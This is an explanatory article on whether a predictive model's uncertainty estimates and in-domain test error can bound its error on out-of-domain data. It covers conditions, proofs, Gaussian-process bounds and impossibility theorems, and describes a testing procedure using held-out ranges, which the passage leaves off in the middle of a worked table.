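# Using a model's in-domain test error as a guide to its out-of-domain error: when the rule holds and when it misleads

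## What does the rule say, and who uses it?

A predictive model uses known inputs to estimate an unknown quantity, and developers fit it to examples where that quantity has been measured. They usually keep some examples out of the fitting, compare the model's predictions for them with the measured values, and report the average error. This in-domain test error describes cases like those used to fit the model. Many users want predictions for other cases, such as untested chemicals or future dates, where nobody can compute the error because no measurements exist. Users do have an uncertainty estimate for each prediction, a number that should be larger where errors are larger. A common rule of thumb uses this number to estimate the error on the new cases from the known test error.

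*When Should You Trust Your Predictions?*, a textbook chapter on modelling in R, fits a linear regression to daily counts of passengers entering one Chicago train station between January 2001 and August 2016. On the last two weeks of that period, which the fit did not use, the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared miss) was 0.865 thousand passengers. The regression also returns a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the true count 95% of the time, and for 15 August 2016 it ran from 16.2 to 24.5 thousand. The chapter then applies the same model to two weeks of June 2020. The interval for 1 June ran from 15.9 to 24.3 thousand, almost exactly as wide. Someone who saw only the predictions would have noticed nothing unusual and expected an error of about 0.865 thousand. The actual error was 17.2 thousand. On 1 June, the model predicted about 20,100 passengers,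 and the actual count was two. The example is a textbook warning, so it does not show how often the rule fails.

### The rule and its parts

The rule is that if a model's uncertainty on new points stays near its in-domain values, its error on those points should be at most its in-domain test error.

The benchmark in this statement is the model's average error on held-out points from the same distribution as its training data. It may be an average of absolute errors, a root-mean-square error or, for a classifier, the share of wrong labels, provided the same measure applies to the new points. The guard is a limit on uncertainty. The user looks at the uncertainty on in-domain points, picks a limit *t*, and keeps only those new points whose uncertainty *u(x)* does not exceed it. These are the cleared points. The conclusion is that their average error is no higher than the benchmark. With *L*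 for the error on a single point,

$$E_{\text{new}}[\,L \mid u(x) \le t\,] \;\le\; E_{\text{in}}[\,L\,]$$

where the left-hand average runs over cleared new points and the right-hand one over all in-domain points. When the inequality fails, and cleared points have a higher average error than the in-domain test error, the result is false reassurance.

Users of the rule define "near" differently. A strict limit is the average in-domain uncertainty. More often, the limit is a high percentile of the in-domain values. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) recommends the 95% or 99% quantile of the uncertainty on a validation set, and *Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Models in Atomistic Simulations* (2025) sets the limit so that 2.5% of in-domain values fall above it. The loosest limit is the largest value seen in-domain.

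The choice of limit matters even when the uncertainty estimate is perfect. Suppose the estimate equals the expected error at every point and ranges in-domain from 0.2 to 0.9, with an average of 0.6. A limit at the average accepts only points with an expected error of 0.6 or less, so the rule holds. A limit at the maximum also accepts points with an expected error of 0.85. If the new points are all close to that value, their average error is about 0.85 and the rule fails. Percentile limits have the same weakness because they are also above the average.

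The rule applies to average error, not to single predictions. Even in-domain, if errors follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, the mean absolute error is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, and about 42% of absolute errors are larger than that. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, point out that a prediction far outside a model's domain can also have a small error by chance. For that reason they also compute errors over groups of points, dividing each group's root-mean-square error by the standard deviation of the measured values.

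### In-domain, out-of-domain and calibrated

In-domain points come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-domain points come from a different one, whether or not their inputs look unusual. Some papers define the terms differently. Schultz and colleagues say that a model's domain has no unique definition, and they try four, including the set of points where errors stay below a cutoff. That definition would make the rule true by construction, because only points with low error would count as in-domain. Defining the terms by where the data come from allows the rule to be tested.

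A distribution can change in more than one way. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For example, a model fitted to pesticides might be applied to pharmaceuticals, which soil microbes break down by the same chemistry. Under conditional shift, the relation itself changes, even if the inputs look the same. This can happen when the molecules are familiar but the soil is much colder and temperature is not among the inputs. Both kinds of shift probably affected the Chicago forecast. Extrapolation is the more specific case of predicting beyond the range, groups or period that the training data cover.

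A guard is needed because test error alone does not show how accurate a model will be on different kinds of data. Morgan and Jacobs (2020) write in *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Materials Science* that what matters most about a model is how accurate it will be for its intended use, and that cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest) measures this only for data resembling the existing database. They cite work on superconductors in which one model was fitted to low-temperature materials and another to high-temperature ones. Each scored well within its own group but had no real ability to predict the other group.

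Two further terms describe how good an uncertainty estimate is. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the model's prediction intervals. Calibration is the wider idea that stated uncertainty should match observed error, and there are several ways to check it. von Borries, Beckwith and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware machine learning to predict non-cancer human toxicity*, used three on models that predict toxic doses:

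- Confidence-based calibration compares coverage with the stated level. Across levels from 1% to 99%, the observed coverage of their better models was off by 1.2 percentage points on average.
- Error-based calibration sorts test chemicals by uncertainty into batches of 42 to 49 and compares the average uncertainty in each batch with its root-mean-square error. The two differed by 13% to 17% on average.
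- Distance-based calibration asks whether uncertainty rises for chemicals unlike those in the training data.

The rule relies on error-based calibration. A model that gives every chemical the same wide interval can have perfect coverage, but its uncertainty is useless for flagging unreliable predictions because it doesn't distinguish easy cases from hard ones.

### The main uncertainty estimates

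A Gaussian process is a regression method that predicts a normal distribution for each input and uses its variance as the uncertainty. Morgan and Jacobs describe this variance as in effect a measure of similarity to the training inputs. The measured outcomes affect the variance only through one overall scale factor, and far from the training data the variance levels off at a constant.

Ensemble disagreement is how much predictions differ among several models trained for the same task, for instance on random resamples of the data. Chemists who simulate atoms with committees of neural networks can monitor this disagreement during a simulation, as in *Committee neural network potentials control generalization errors and enable active learning* (2020).

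Interval methods produce a range directly. Quantile regression estimates quantiles of the outcome for given inputs, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. Conformal prediction sizes its ranges from the errors on a separate calibration set. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) states the guarantee that the range contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the miss rate the user has chosen. In the simplest form of the method, the range has the same width everywhere, so a guard based on width would let every point through. The guarantee also requires exchangeability. Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026) explain in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations* that, in practice, this means new cases come from the same distribution as the data used to build and calibrate the model, a condition that out-of-domain use breaks.

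For classifiers, the usual estimate is confidence, the probability the model assigns to its chosen class. The textbook chapter with the Chicago forecast gives a simulated example with two classes and 50 test points. Withholding the nine predictions with probabilities within 0.15 of 50% raised accuracy from 78% to 80%, a modest gain for losing almost a fifth of the predictions. *What classifiers know what they don't?* (2021) describes a general form of the guard step for image classifiers, which treats images with small uncertainty as in-domain and those with large uncertainty as out-of-domain, and declines to classify the out-of-domain images.

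Measuring distance to the training data requires no probability model. The distance can be measured between raw inputs, but Janet, Duan and colleagues measure it in a neural network's latent space, its internal representation of the inputs. Environmental map-makers use distance to mark out what they call an area of applicability. In the Chicago example, distance did better than the prediction intervals. The first five days of June 2020 lay farther from the centre of the training data than at least 99.7% of the training days, so a limit at the 95th percentile would have rejected them. A limit at the maximum would have accepted them, because a few training days lay even farther out.

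### Who uses it

The rule seems to have no founding paper. Several fields developed their own versions of it separately, and chemical regulation has put its version in writing most fully. Chemical regulators use quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs), models that predict a property of a chemical from its structure. In 2004, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on the *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*, which list five pieces of information that should accompany such a model. The third is "a defined domain of applicability", which is needed because, according to the explanatory note, a QSAR yields reliable predictions only for certain types of structure, physical and chemical properties, and mechanisms of action.

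The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) comes closer to the rule. It describes the applicability domain as the space in which a model "makes predictions with a given reliability", and it takes the model's overall performance as the baseline for judging a new prediction. For a model with a continuous outcome, an assessor can expect "a similar standard error" on the new substance. The framework shares the rule's benchmark and conclusion, but its safeguard is looser because it prescribes no particular way to draw the domain. It also calls for further checks, including the model's performance on similar substances. Under the framework, a prediction for a substance clearly outside the domain should go no further without a valid justification.

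Hosni and colleagues note that some chemists consider a separate domain check redundant once a model reports its uncertainty. They call this assumption unsafe because the uncertainty estimate may itself become unreliable on unfamiliar molecules. *Odor-Sight* (Sobral, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026), a web tool that predicts whether a molecule has a smell, reports a confidence score and separately checks the molecule's distance from the training data. The limit is the 95th percentile of the distances among the training molecules. In materials research, *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) applies the domain method of Schultz and colleagues to a search for surfaces that hold their electrons unusually tightly or loosely. It bases the cutoff on a tolerable level of error instead of a percentile, and gives candidates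 outside the cutoff the lowest priority for computationally demanding follow-up calculations.

A model of how long chemicals last in soil follows the rule most closely. In *Confidently Uncertain*, Salz, Cordero Solano and colleagues (2026) trained a Gaussian process on the soil half-lives of 867 pesticides and pesticide breakdown products. (European rules class a substance as persistent when its half-life in soil exceeds 120 days.) The cross-validated root-mean-square error was 0.79 in base-10 logarithms of days, roughly a factor of six in the half-life. They suggest an upper limit of 0.7 on the uncertainty of an "acceptable" prediction, which corresponds to a factor of five. This limit equals the average uncertainty in their test sets, so it is the strict reading of "near". They rely on uncertainty alone, without a separate similarity check, because small uncertainties went with small errors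 in cross-validation.

They then applied the model to 819 breakdown products whose half-lives nobody had reported. The uncertainties ran from 0.39 to 1.12, and 493 products, or 60%, fell within the limit. Salz and colleagues' abstract comes close to stating the rule, which they do not write as an inequality: "the predictions are reliable when the confidence in the prediction is high". A reader who uses the 493 predictions will naturally expect errors of about 0.79 or less.

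Salz and colleagues count the breakdown products, which are closely related to the training compounds, as interpolation, and chemicals on the general market as extrapolation. Yet the average uncertainty was only slightly higher for the market chemicals, at 0.75 against 0.68. They also tested the model on 25 outside compounds with known half-lives, mostly pharmaceuticals and industrial chemicals. The root-mean-square error was 1.46, a factor of nearly thirty, although two established tools did slightly worse on the same compounds. Because that figure combines all 25 compounds, it doesn't show whether those with uncertainty below 0.7 had the error of 0.79 that the rule predicts.

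## What has to be true for the rule to hold?

The soil model's low uncertainties for pesticide breakdown products imply an error of 0.79 or less only if a given uncertainty corresponds to the same error for those products as it did in cross-validation. The rule follows from this requirement and two others.

### Three conditions and a proof

Let *g*in(*u*) be the expected error of in-domain points whose uncertainty is *u*, and *g*new(*u*) the expected error of new points with that uncertainty. The rule follows from three conditions:

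1. Stability: at every uncertainty found among the cleared points, the expected error is no higher in the new domain than in the old one, so *g*new(*u*) ≤ *g*in(*u*).
2. Ordering: *g*in(*u*) never decreases as *u* grows.
3. Dominance: for every value *s*, the share of cleared new points with uncertainty above *s* is no larger than the share of in-domain points above *s*. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.

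With *U* for the uncertainty of a randomly chosen point, the proof takes two lines:

$$E_{\text{new}}[L \mid U \le t] = E_{\text{new}}[g_{\text{new}}(U) \mid U \le t] \;\le\; E_{\text{new}}[g_{\text{in}}(U) \mid U \le t] \quad \text{(stability)}$$

$$E_{\text{new}}[g_{\text{in}}(U) \mid U \le t] \;\le\; E_{\text{in}}[g_{\text{in}}(U)] = E_{\text{in}}[L] \quad \text{(ordering and dominance)}$$

To see why the second line holds, we can take equal numbers of cleared and in-domain points and sort each list by uncertainty. Dominance means that each cleared point is no more uncertain than the in-domain point in the same position. By the ordering condition, *g*in is then no higher at the cleared point than at that in-domain point.

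None of the conditions requires the estimate to be calibrated. An estimate that is ten times too large everywhere works just as well, provided that a given value corresponds to the same expected error in both domains. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because meeting one by a wide margin can make up for narrowly failing another.

A user can check dominance and ordering, but not stability. Dominance involves only the uncertainties, which the user has for every point. Checking ordering requires errors on in-domain test points, which the user also has. Checking stability requires errors on the new points, which the user doesn't have and is using the rule to estimate.

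Dominance is unnecessary if the limit *t* is strict enough. If *g*in(*t*) is at most the test error, stability and ordering keep the expected error at each cleared uncertainty no higher than the test error, however the cleared points are spread. The average in-domain uncertainty is a strict enough limit when *g*in is a straight line or curves upward. For squared error, it curves upward when the uncertainty is a correct standard deviation, because then *g*in(*u*) = *u*². If the curve flattens out, the average can be too loose a limit. For example, if half the in-domain points have *u* = 0, half have *u* = 1, and *g*in(*u*) = √*u*, the test error is 0.5, but a new point at the average uncertainty of 0.5 has an expected error of 0.71.

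### A worked example

Suppose a third of in-domain points have an uncertainty of 0.1, a third 0.2 and a third 0.6, and the expected error equals the uncertainty. The test error is then the average, 0.3. Each new domain in the table violates exactly one of the three conditions.

| Broken condition | Uncertainties of new points | Their expected errors | Average error on new points |
|---|---|---|---|
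| None (same as in-domain) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Dominance | all 0.6 | all 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stability | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Ordering | all 0.1 | all 0.6 | 0.6 |

If all the new points have an uncertainty of 0.6, a limit set at the largest in-domain uncertainty accepts them all, even though their expected error is twice the test error. A histogram of the uncertainties would show the problem.

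In the stability row, *g* has doubled but the two histograms of uncertainties are identical, so no comparison of uncertainties can detect the failure. A limit at 0.3, the in-domain average, gives some protection. It accepts the points at 0.1 and 0.2, whose errors now average 0.3, the same as the test error. If *g* had tripled, their errors would have averaged 0.45, above the test error.

The ordering row needs a different in-domain model, one whose expected error falls as its uncertainty rises: 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 at uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The test error is still 0.3, but the most confident predictions are the worst. Sorting the test points by uncertainty would reveal this before anyone used the model.

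### Why covariate shift does not guarantee stability

Under covariate shift, the relation between input and outcome stays the same, but the error at a given uncertainty can still change because inputs with different expected errors can share the same uncertainty. Suppose that half the in-domain points at *u* = 0.2 are easy, with an expected error of 0.1, and half are hard, with an expected error of 0.3. If the new domain contains only the hard ones, the expected error at *u* = 0.2 rises from 0.2 to 0.3, even though the expected error on each input is unchanged.

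Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove the exact condition for classifiers. Let *S* be the classifier's confidence and *p*(*X*) the true probability of a class given the input. Under covariate shift, the frequency of the class at confidence *s* is the same in both domains if and only if

$$E_{\text{in}}[\,p(X) \mid S = s\,] = E_{\text{new}}[\,p(X) \mid S = s\,]$$

The inputs that receive a given confidence can therefore differ between domains, as long as the average true probability among them stays the same. In their example, the in-domain inputs centre on −0.5 and the new ones on +0.5. The confidence is 1 − 0.25*x*² and the true probability is 1 − 0.5|*x*|. Both formulas give the same value for *x* and −*x*, so it makes no difference which side of zero the inputs come from. The classifier is badly calibrated, with a confidence of 0.75 where the true probability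 is 0.5, but stability requires only that it be equally badly calibrated in both domains, as it is here.

Such symmetry is a special case. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) gives a synthetic two-class example where the relation between input and class is the same in both domains, yet calibrating on in-domain labels produces different results from calibrating on labels from the new domain. Users can also upset stability by how they choose new cases, since picking those with the highest predicted scores favours predictions that happen to be too high.

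### The strongest case for the rule

The rule has its best theoretical support in Gaussian process interpolation, which fits a function through exact, noise-free measurements. The user chooses a kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′), a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. Each kernel defines a space of functions, known as its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and a norm ‖*f*‖ that is larger for rougher functions. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, set out a classical bound for any function *f* in that space. If its norm is at most *B*, the prediction *f̂*(*x*) satisfies

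$$|f(x) - \hat f(x)| \;\le\; \|f\|\,\sigma(x) \;\le\; B\,\sigma(x)$$

where σ(*x*) is the posterior standard deviation, the uncertainty that the Gaussian process attaches to its prediction at *x*.

The proof is short. In a kernel's function space, the value *f*(*x*) equals the inner product of *f* with the function *k*(·, *x*). The prediction is a weighted sum of the measured values, Σ*w*ᵢ*f*(*x*ᵢ), so it is the inner product of *f* with Σ*w*ᵢ*k*(·, *x*ᵢ). The error is therefore the inner product of *f* with the difference between these two functions,

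$$r_x = k(\cdot, x) - \sum_i w_i\, k(\cdot, x_i)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error is at most ‖*f*‖ times the norm of *r*ₓ, and that norm is exactly σ(*x*).

The bound does not depend on whether *x* lies in-domain. If *B* = 2 and σ(*x*) = 0.3, the error is at most 0.6 in either domain. The worst-case error at uncertainty *u* is *Bu*, which increases with *u* and is the same in both domains, so the worst case satisfies stability and ordering. If the cleared points also satisfy dominance, their average bound is no higher than the in-domain average bound. The user doesn't need to know *B* for this comparison, because *B* multiplies both averages.

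But the test error is a measured average, and it can be far below the bound. Kanagawa and colleagues also show that for each *x* some function of norm *B* has an error of exactly *B*σ(*x*). That function is a multiple of *r*ₓ, which equals zero at every training input. Adding a multiple of *r*ₓ to the true function changes its value at *x* but not the training data, the predictions or the uncertainties. If *x* is far from the in-domain test points, the errors at those points hardly change either.

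Suppose *B* = 2, the fitted function has norm 1, and σ = 0.3 both at the test points and at a new point. The test error might be 0.05 because the true function happens to be smooth there. Given the same data, the error at the new point could still be about 0.5, since √(2² − 1²) × 0.3 ≈ 0.52. Equal uncertainty guarantees only an equal upper bound on the error, which isn't enough for the rule to hold.

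The gap closes if we assume that the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process with the chosen kernel. The expected squared error at *x* then equals σ(*x*)², so *g*(*u*) = *u*² in both domains, and the rule holds for mean squared error whenever dominance does. This expectation is over all the functions the process could have produced, but a user has only one. Kanagawa and colleagues also warn that, with a kernel fixed in advance, the intervals are not well calibrated unless the function is such a draw.

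### Noise, wrong kernels and the unknown norm

Real measurements contain noise. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, prove a version of the bound for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most βσ(*x*) at every *x* simultaneously, where

$$\beta = B + R\sqrt{\log\det(K + \bar\lambda I) - 2\log\delta}$$

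Here *R* limits the size of the noise, *K* is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and λ̄ is the larger of 1 and the noise variance used in the model. Because β is the same for every *x*, inputs with equal uncertainty again have equal bounds.

They tested the bound on 50 artificial functions, drawing 10,000 training sets of 50 noisy points for each function. With the correct kernel, β was between about 4.2 and 5.0, and the true function stayed inside the band in every repetition, even when δ was set to allow exceptions in one case out of ten. The typical error was therefore well within the bound, and this gap makes a worst-case bound a poor substitute for a measured error.

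The guarantee also assumes a suitable kernel. Most kernels have a length-scale, roughly the distance over which the function's values remain closely related. Changing it can change the uncertainty at a point even when the data stay the same. For example, suppose there is a single noise-free measurement and the kernel is the common squared-exponential, exp(−*d*²/2ℓ²) for inputs a distance *d* apart. At a distance of 0.2 from the measurement, the uncertainty is 0.80 with a length-scale ℓ of 0.2, and 0.38 with a length-scale of 0.5.

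Fiedler and colleagues prove that the bound stays valid when the assumed length-scale is too short, because the resulting function space still contains the smoother true function. When the true length-scale was 0.5 and the model used 0.2, the band again contained the function every time. When the true length-scale was 0.2 and the model used 0.5, the guarantee no longer held. The band failed more often than allowed for 2 of the 50 functions at δ = 0.1, and for 13 of them at δ = 0.0001. These failures appeared with only the less common of the two methods for generating test functions, so a simulation can miss the failures that a wrong kernel causes.

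Fiedler and colleagues also derive a wider band that allows for a limited mismatch between kernels. It contained every function in every repetition, but its average width was about 95 on data with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, so it is of little use for deciding which predictions to trust.

Computing the bound requires a value for *B*, which data alone cannot supply. The fitted function has the smallest norm of all functions that pass through the measurements, so its norm is only a lower limit for the true function's norm. The same problem arises in safe Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm searches for the best settings of a machine while trying to avoid dangerous ones. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reviews the known formulas for the norm and concludes that they appear unsuitable for deriving upper bounds. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications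 for control* (2025) calls the need to know *B* "a severe limitation" and cites experiments in which too low a value led to significant safety violations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) addresses the problem with an algorithm that deliberately over-estimates the norm from data, and proves safety guarantees for it. Any such proof must assume something about the function between the measurements, since adding a large multiple of *r*ₓ raises the norm without changing the data points.

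### What the variance formula leaves out

The Gaussian process variance at a new input *x* is

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

where **k**(*x*) lists the kernel values between *x* and each training input, and λ is the assumed noise variance, zero for exact measurements. The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is the reduction that comes from having training inputs nearby.

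The formula contains no measured outcomes. In the single-measurement example, the uncertainty at a distance of 0.2 is 0.80 whether the measured value was 3 or 300. With the kernel, its length-scale and the noise variance fixed, the variance depends only on where the inputs are, so conditional shift cannot affect it. In the earlier case of colder soil, suppose every half-life becomes five times longer. The uncertainties don't change, but every true value rises by 0.70 on the soil model's base-10 logarithmic scale. If the model's errors previously averaged zero with a root-mean-square of 0.79, the root-mean-square error rises to about 1.05.

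Even new measurements would not help while the settings stay fixed. Adding the cold-region half-lives to the training data would lower the uncertainty near them, no matter how badly they disagreed with the old measurements.

Kanagawa and colleagues attribute this property to the assumption that the model is correctly specified, and say the property can produce miscalibrated uncertainties when the model is wrong, as it usually is. Their remedy is to fit the kernel's settings to the measured outcomes, for example by maximum likelihood. The variance then depends on the training outcomes, but those outcomes don't reflect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes that happens only in the new domain.

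Some neural-network uncertainties have a similar form. Bigi, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks*, treat the last layer of a trained network as a linear model, which gives

$$\sigma^2(x) \;\propto\; \mathbf{f}(x)^{\top}(F^{\top}F)^{-1}\mathbf{f}(x)$$

Here **f**(*x*) is the network's internal representation of the new input, and *F* collects the representations of the training inputs. Training outcomes shape these representations as the network learns, but the formula does not use those outcomes, and it cannot use outcomes from the new domain. Ensemble disagreement depends more directly on the training outcomes, but it does not measure any error the members share.

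### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Several theorems show that even a cleverer estimate with access to unlimited new inputs cannot do better unless the user assumes some link between the two domains.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, give an example on the line from 0 to 1. Training inputs lie at the odd multiples of a small spacing and are all labelled 0. New inputs lie at the even multiples and are all labelled 1. Every new input except zero is midway between two neighbouring points in the training distribution, so most measures of distance or uncertainty would be low for it. The covariate shift assumption holds because no input appears in both domains, so none has two different labels. A classifier that always predicts 0 has no in-domain errors but is wrong on every new input.

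The general proof uses two labellings that agree on the training data and give opposite labels to the new inputs. Any classifier's error rates under the two labellings add up to 1, so if it is wrong on 5% of new points under one, it is wrong on 95% under the other. No learning method can use the training data to determine which labelling is correct, because the data are the same under both. The kernel bound avoids this problem only because it assumes that the function's norm is at most *B*, which rules out functions that flip between neighbouring points, since their norms are very large.

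An earlier line of work shows where the missing information sits. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that, apart from a term for limited sample size, every classifier *h* from a given class satisfies

$$\text{err}_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; \text{err}_{\text{in}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda^{*}$$

The term *d* measures how much the inputs differ between the domains, in ways that matter to classifiers of that class. Users can estimate it without labels, in effect by training a model to tell the two sets apart. The term λ* is the smallest combined error, in-domain plus new, that any single classifier in the class achieves. In the odd-and-even example *d* is tiny and λ* is close to 1, so almost all of the failure is in the term that nobody can compute without labels from the new domain. Even when both terms are zero, the bound guarantees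 only that the new error is no higher than the in-domain error, which the rule already assumes.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) show in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on a new domain can't be determined unless the assumptions about the shift allow just one relation between inputs and labels there. This holds even if the user knows the exact in-domain distribution of inputs and labels and the exact distribution of inputs in the new domain.

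A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this affects the rule. At one clinic, half the patients are ill, and a test comes back positive for 60% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. A classifier that calls patients ill when they test positive has an error rate of 25% overall, 14% among patients who test positive and 31% among those who test negative. If each patient's uncertainty is the error rate for their test result, the uncertainties are perfectly calibrated. At a second clinic, 55% of patients test positive, compared with 35% at the first. More patients now have the lower uncertainty, so ordering and dominance both hold, and the rule predicts an error of at most 25%.

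Whether the prediction is right depends on why there are more positives. If the chance of illness given each test result is the same as before, the error is 22% and the rule holds. But if the second clinic has more ill patients and the test works as before for both the ill and the healthy, then 90% of its patients are ill, the classifier misses 40% of those, and the overall error is 37%. The test results look identical in both cases. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift.

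### Assumptions that link the domains

The theorems still allow bounds that assume a stated link between the two domains. The most common link is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome does not, together with overlap, where every kind of new input also occurs in-domain. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this unchanged relation as the common assumption of methods that estimate performance without labels. With both conditions in place, the user can estimate the new error by averaging the in-domain errors, giving more weight to inputs that are more frequent in the new domain. When few in-domain points resemble the new inputs, those points receive very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable, a criticism that Dong and colleagues repeat.

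Reweighting cannot help when the new inputs lie outside the range of the data, because there are no observations there to reweight. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, note that the data do not determine the expected outcome there without a further assumption. They assume that the function's derivatives are no more extreme outside the data than inside. For instance, if the slope inside the data ranges from −1 to 2 and the function equals 5 at the edge, then three units beyond the edge it must lie between 2 and 11. The bounds widen with distance, as a good uncertainty estimate should, but they fail if the function changes more steeply outside the data than it did inside.

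Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound a classifier's out-of-domain error by training a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on in-domain inputs and disagree with it on new ones. The critic's labels represent a possible truth under which the first classifier would do badly on the new inputs. The bound is the in-domain error plus the increase in disagreement between the two classifiers from in-domain to new inputs, with a small allowance for sample size. It assumes that the real labels produce no larger an increase than the critic does. On image benchmarks the bound held in nearly every case, including shifts that cut accuracy by as much as 70%.

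But the assumption is hardly weaker than the conclusion. Rosenfeld and Garg note that the two are equivalent except for the allowance for sample size, so the bound's record on benchmarks is evidence that the assumption often holds for images. The bound also depends on finding a strong critic, and *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) stresses that the bound's accuracy depends critically on how well the training estimates the gap. This method cannot provide all that the rule requires. A critic identical to the first classifier gives a gap of zero, so the largest possible gap is never negative and the bound cannot fall below the in-domain error. It equals the in-domain error only if no critic gives a gap above zero.

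Instead of relying on an assumption, one can measure some outcomes in the new domain. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labelled examples this takes for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. These classifiers use a cutoff for each class, chosen so that the set includes the true label with a given probability. Even unlimited inputs from the new domain cannot determine these cutoffs without labels. For ten classes, 90% coverage in each and 90% confidence in the whole result, the paper's procedure needs at least 51 labelled examples per class before it can return a cutoff that excludes anything. Beyond that minimum, halving the error in the cutoffs takes about four times as many labels.

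## How can the rule be tested on held-out ranges and groups?

Checking the rule in a new domain takes labels from that domain, but people use the rule because they have few or none. They can simulate a new domain with an extrapolation split, which holds out a whole range, group or period of the labelled data they have. They then fit the model to the rest. Since they know the outcomes in the held-out part, they can compute both sides of the rule's inequality.

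### The procedure

1. Pick the variable along which the model will be used. For a model that will serve new laboratories, this is the laboratory. For a forecast, it is time.
2. Hold out one range, cluster, group or later period of that variable.
3. Set aside a random part of the remaining data as in-domain test points.
4. Refit the model on what is left, repeating every step that learns from data, including the choice of settings and any adjustment of the uncertainty estimate.
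5. Compute the in-domain test error and the in-domain uncertainties from the points set aside in step 3, never from training points. Set the limit as in real use, for instance at the 95th percentile, and mark the held-out points that fall within it as cleared.
6. Compare the mean error of the cleared points with the in-domain test error. If it is higher, the result is false reassurance.
7. Repeat the comparison at matched uncertainty, by checking whether cleared points have larger errors than in-domain points with the same uncertainty.
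8. Report the share of held-out points cleared. A split that clears nothing leaves the rule untested.
9. Go through the other ranges or groups in the same way, and count each split as one trial, however many points it contains.

Step 7 is a direct check of stability, the condition that users cannot check in the real new domain.

Researchers can easily carry out only part of step 4. Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026), in *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, obtain uncertainties from a trained weather model by adding randomness to its internal calculations. One setting controls how far the resulting forecasts spread. They chose this setting on data from 2016 with one season left out, then tested it on that season in 2017 and 2018. Leaving out June to August made no difference. Leaving out December to February made the winter intervals 11% narrower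 and raised a miscalibration score, for which zero is perfect, from 0.041 to 0.053. But the weather model had already trained on every season from 1979 to 2015. The experiment therefore tests whether the scale of the uncertainty carries over to a new season, but not whether the forecasts would be accurate in a season the model hadn't trained on.

The warning about training points in step 5 matters because a model is usually more certain, and more accurate, on points it has seen. Feng, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on uncertainty in *SPARC*, their paper on a system of the same name that combines several models to choose experiments on new materials. In one test on catalysts, they held out one end of the range of inputs. The average uncertainty there was 1.27 times the average at the training points, but only 1.13 times the average at in-domain points that the model had not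 trained on. About half of the apparent rise came from using training points as the baseline. In a second dataset, the choice of baseline hardly mattered, with ratios of 1.75 and 1.73.

An in-domain test error has to be measured on data the model did not train on. Pedersen, Ramalho and Andrijauskas (2026), in *How Far Does a Random Forest Generalize from a 54-Run LAMMPS+SPICA Benchmark?*, trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict how long a molecular simulation takes when the user divides it among processors in different ways. Their main reported error is 0.49 seconds, or 4% of the average run time, but they measured it on the same 54 runs they used to train the model. It would therefore be too small as an in-domain test error, and they treat it as a lower limit for judging other results.

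### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model predicts the daily electricity use of buildings. Its developers have data from five cities and want to use the model in a sixth, so they refit it with each of the five held out in turn. The numbers are invented, and the in-domain results are the same after every refit to keep the arithmetic short. Of 100 in-domain test points, 50 have an uncertainty of 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh), 40 have 20 and 10 have 40. The average error at each level equals the uncertainty, so the test error is 17 kWh. The developers set the limit at the 90th percentile of uncertainty, which is 20 kWh. Each city has 50 points.

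| City held out | Cleared points | Their mean error (kWh) | In-domain error at the same uncertainties (kWh) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 at 10 kWh, 20 at 20 kWh | 15 | 15 | Rule holds |
| B | 40 at 10 kWh, 5 at 20 kWh | 15.6 | 11.1 | Rule holds |
| C | None | – | – | Untested |
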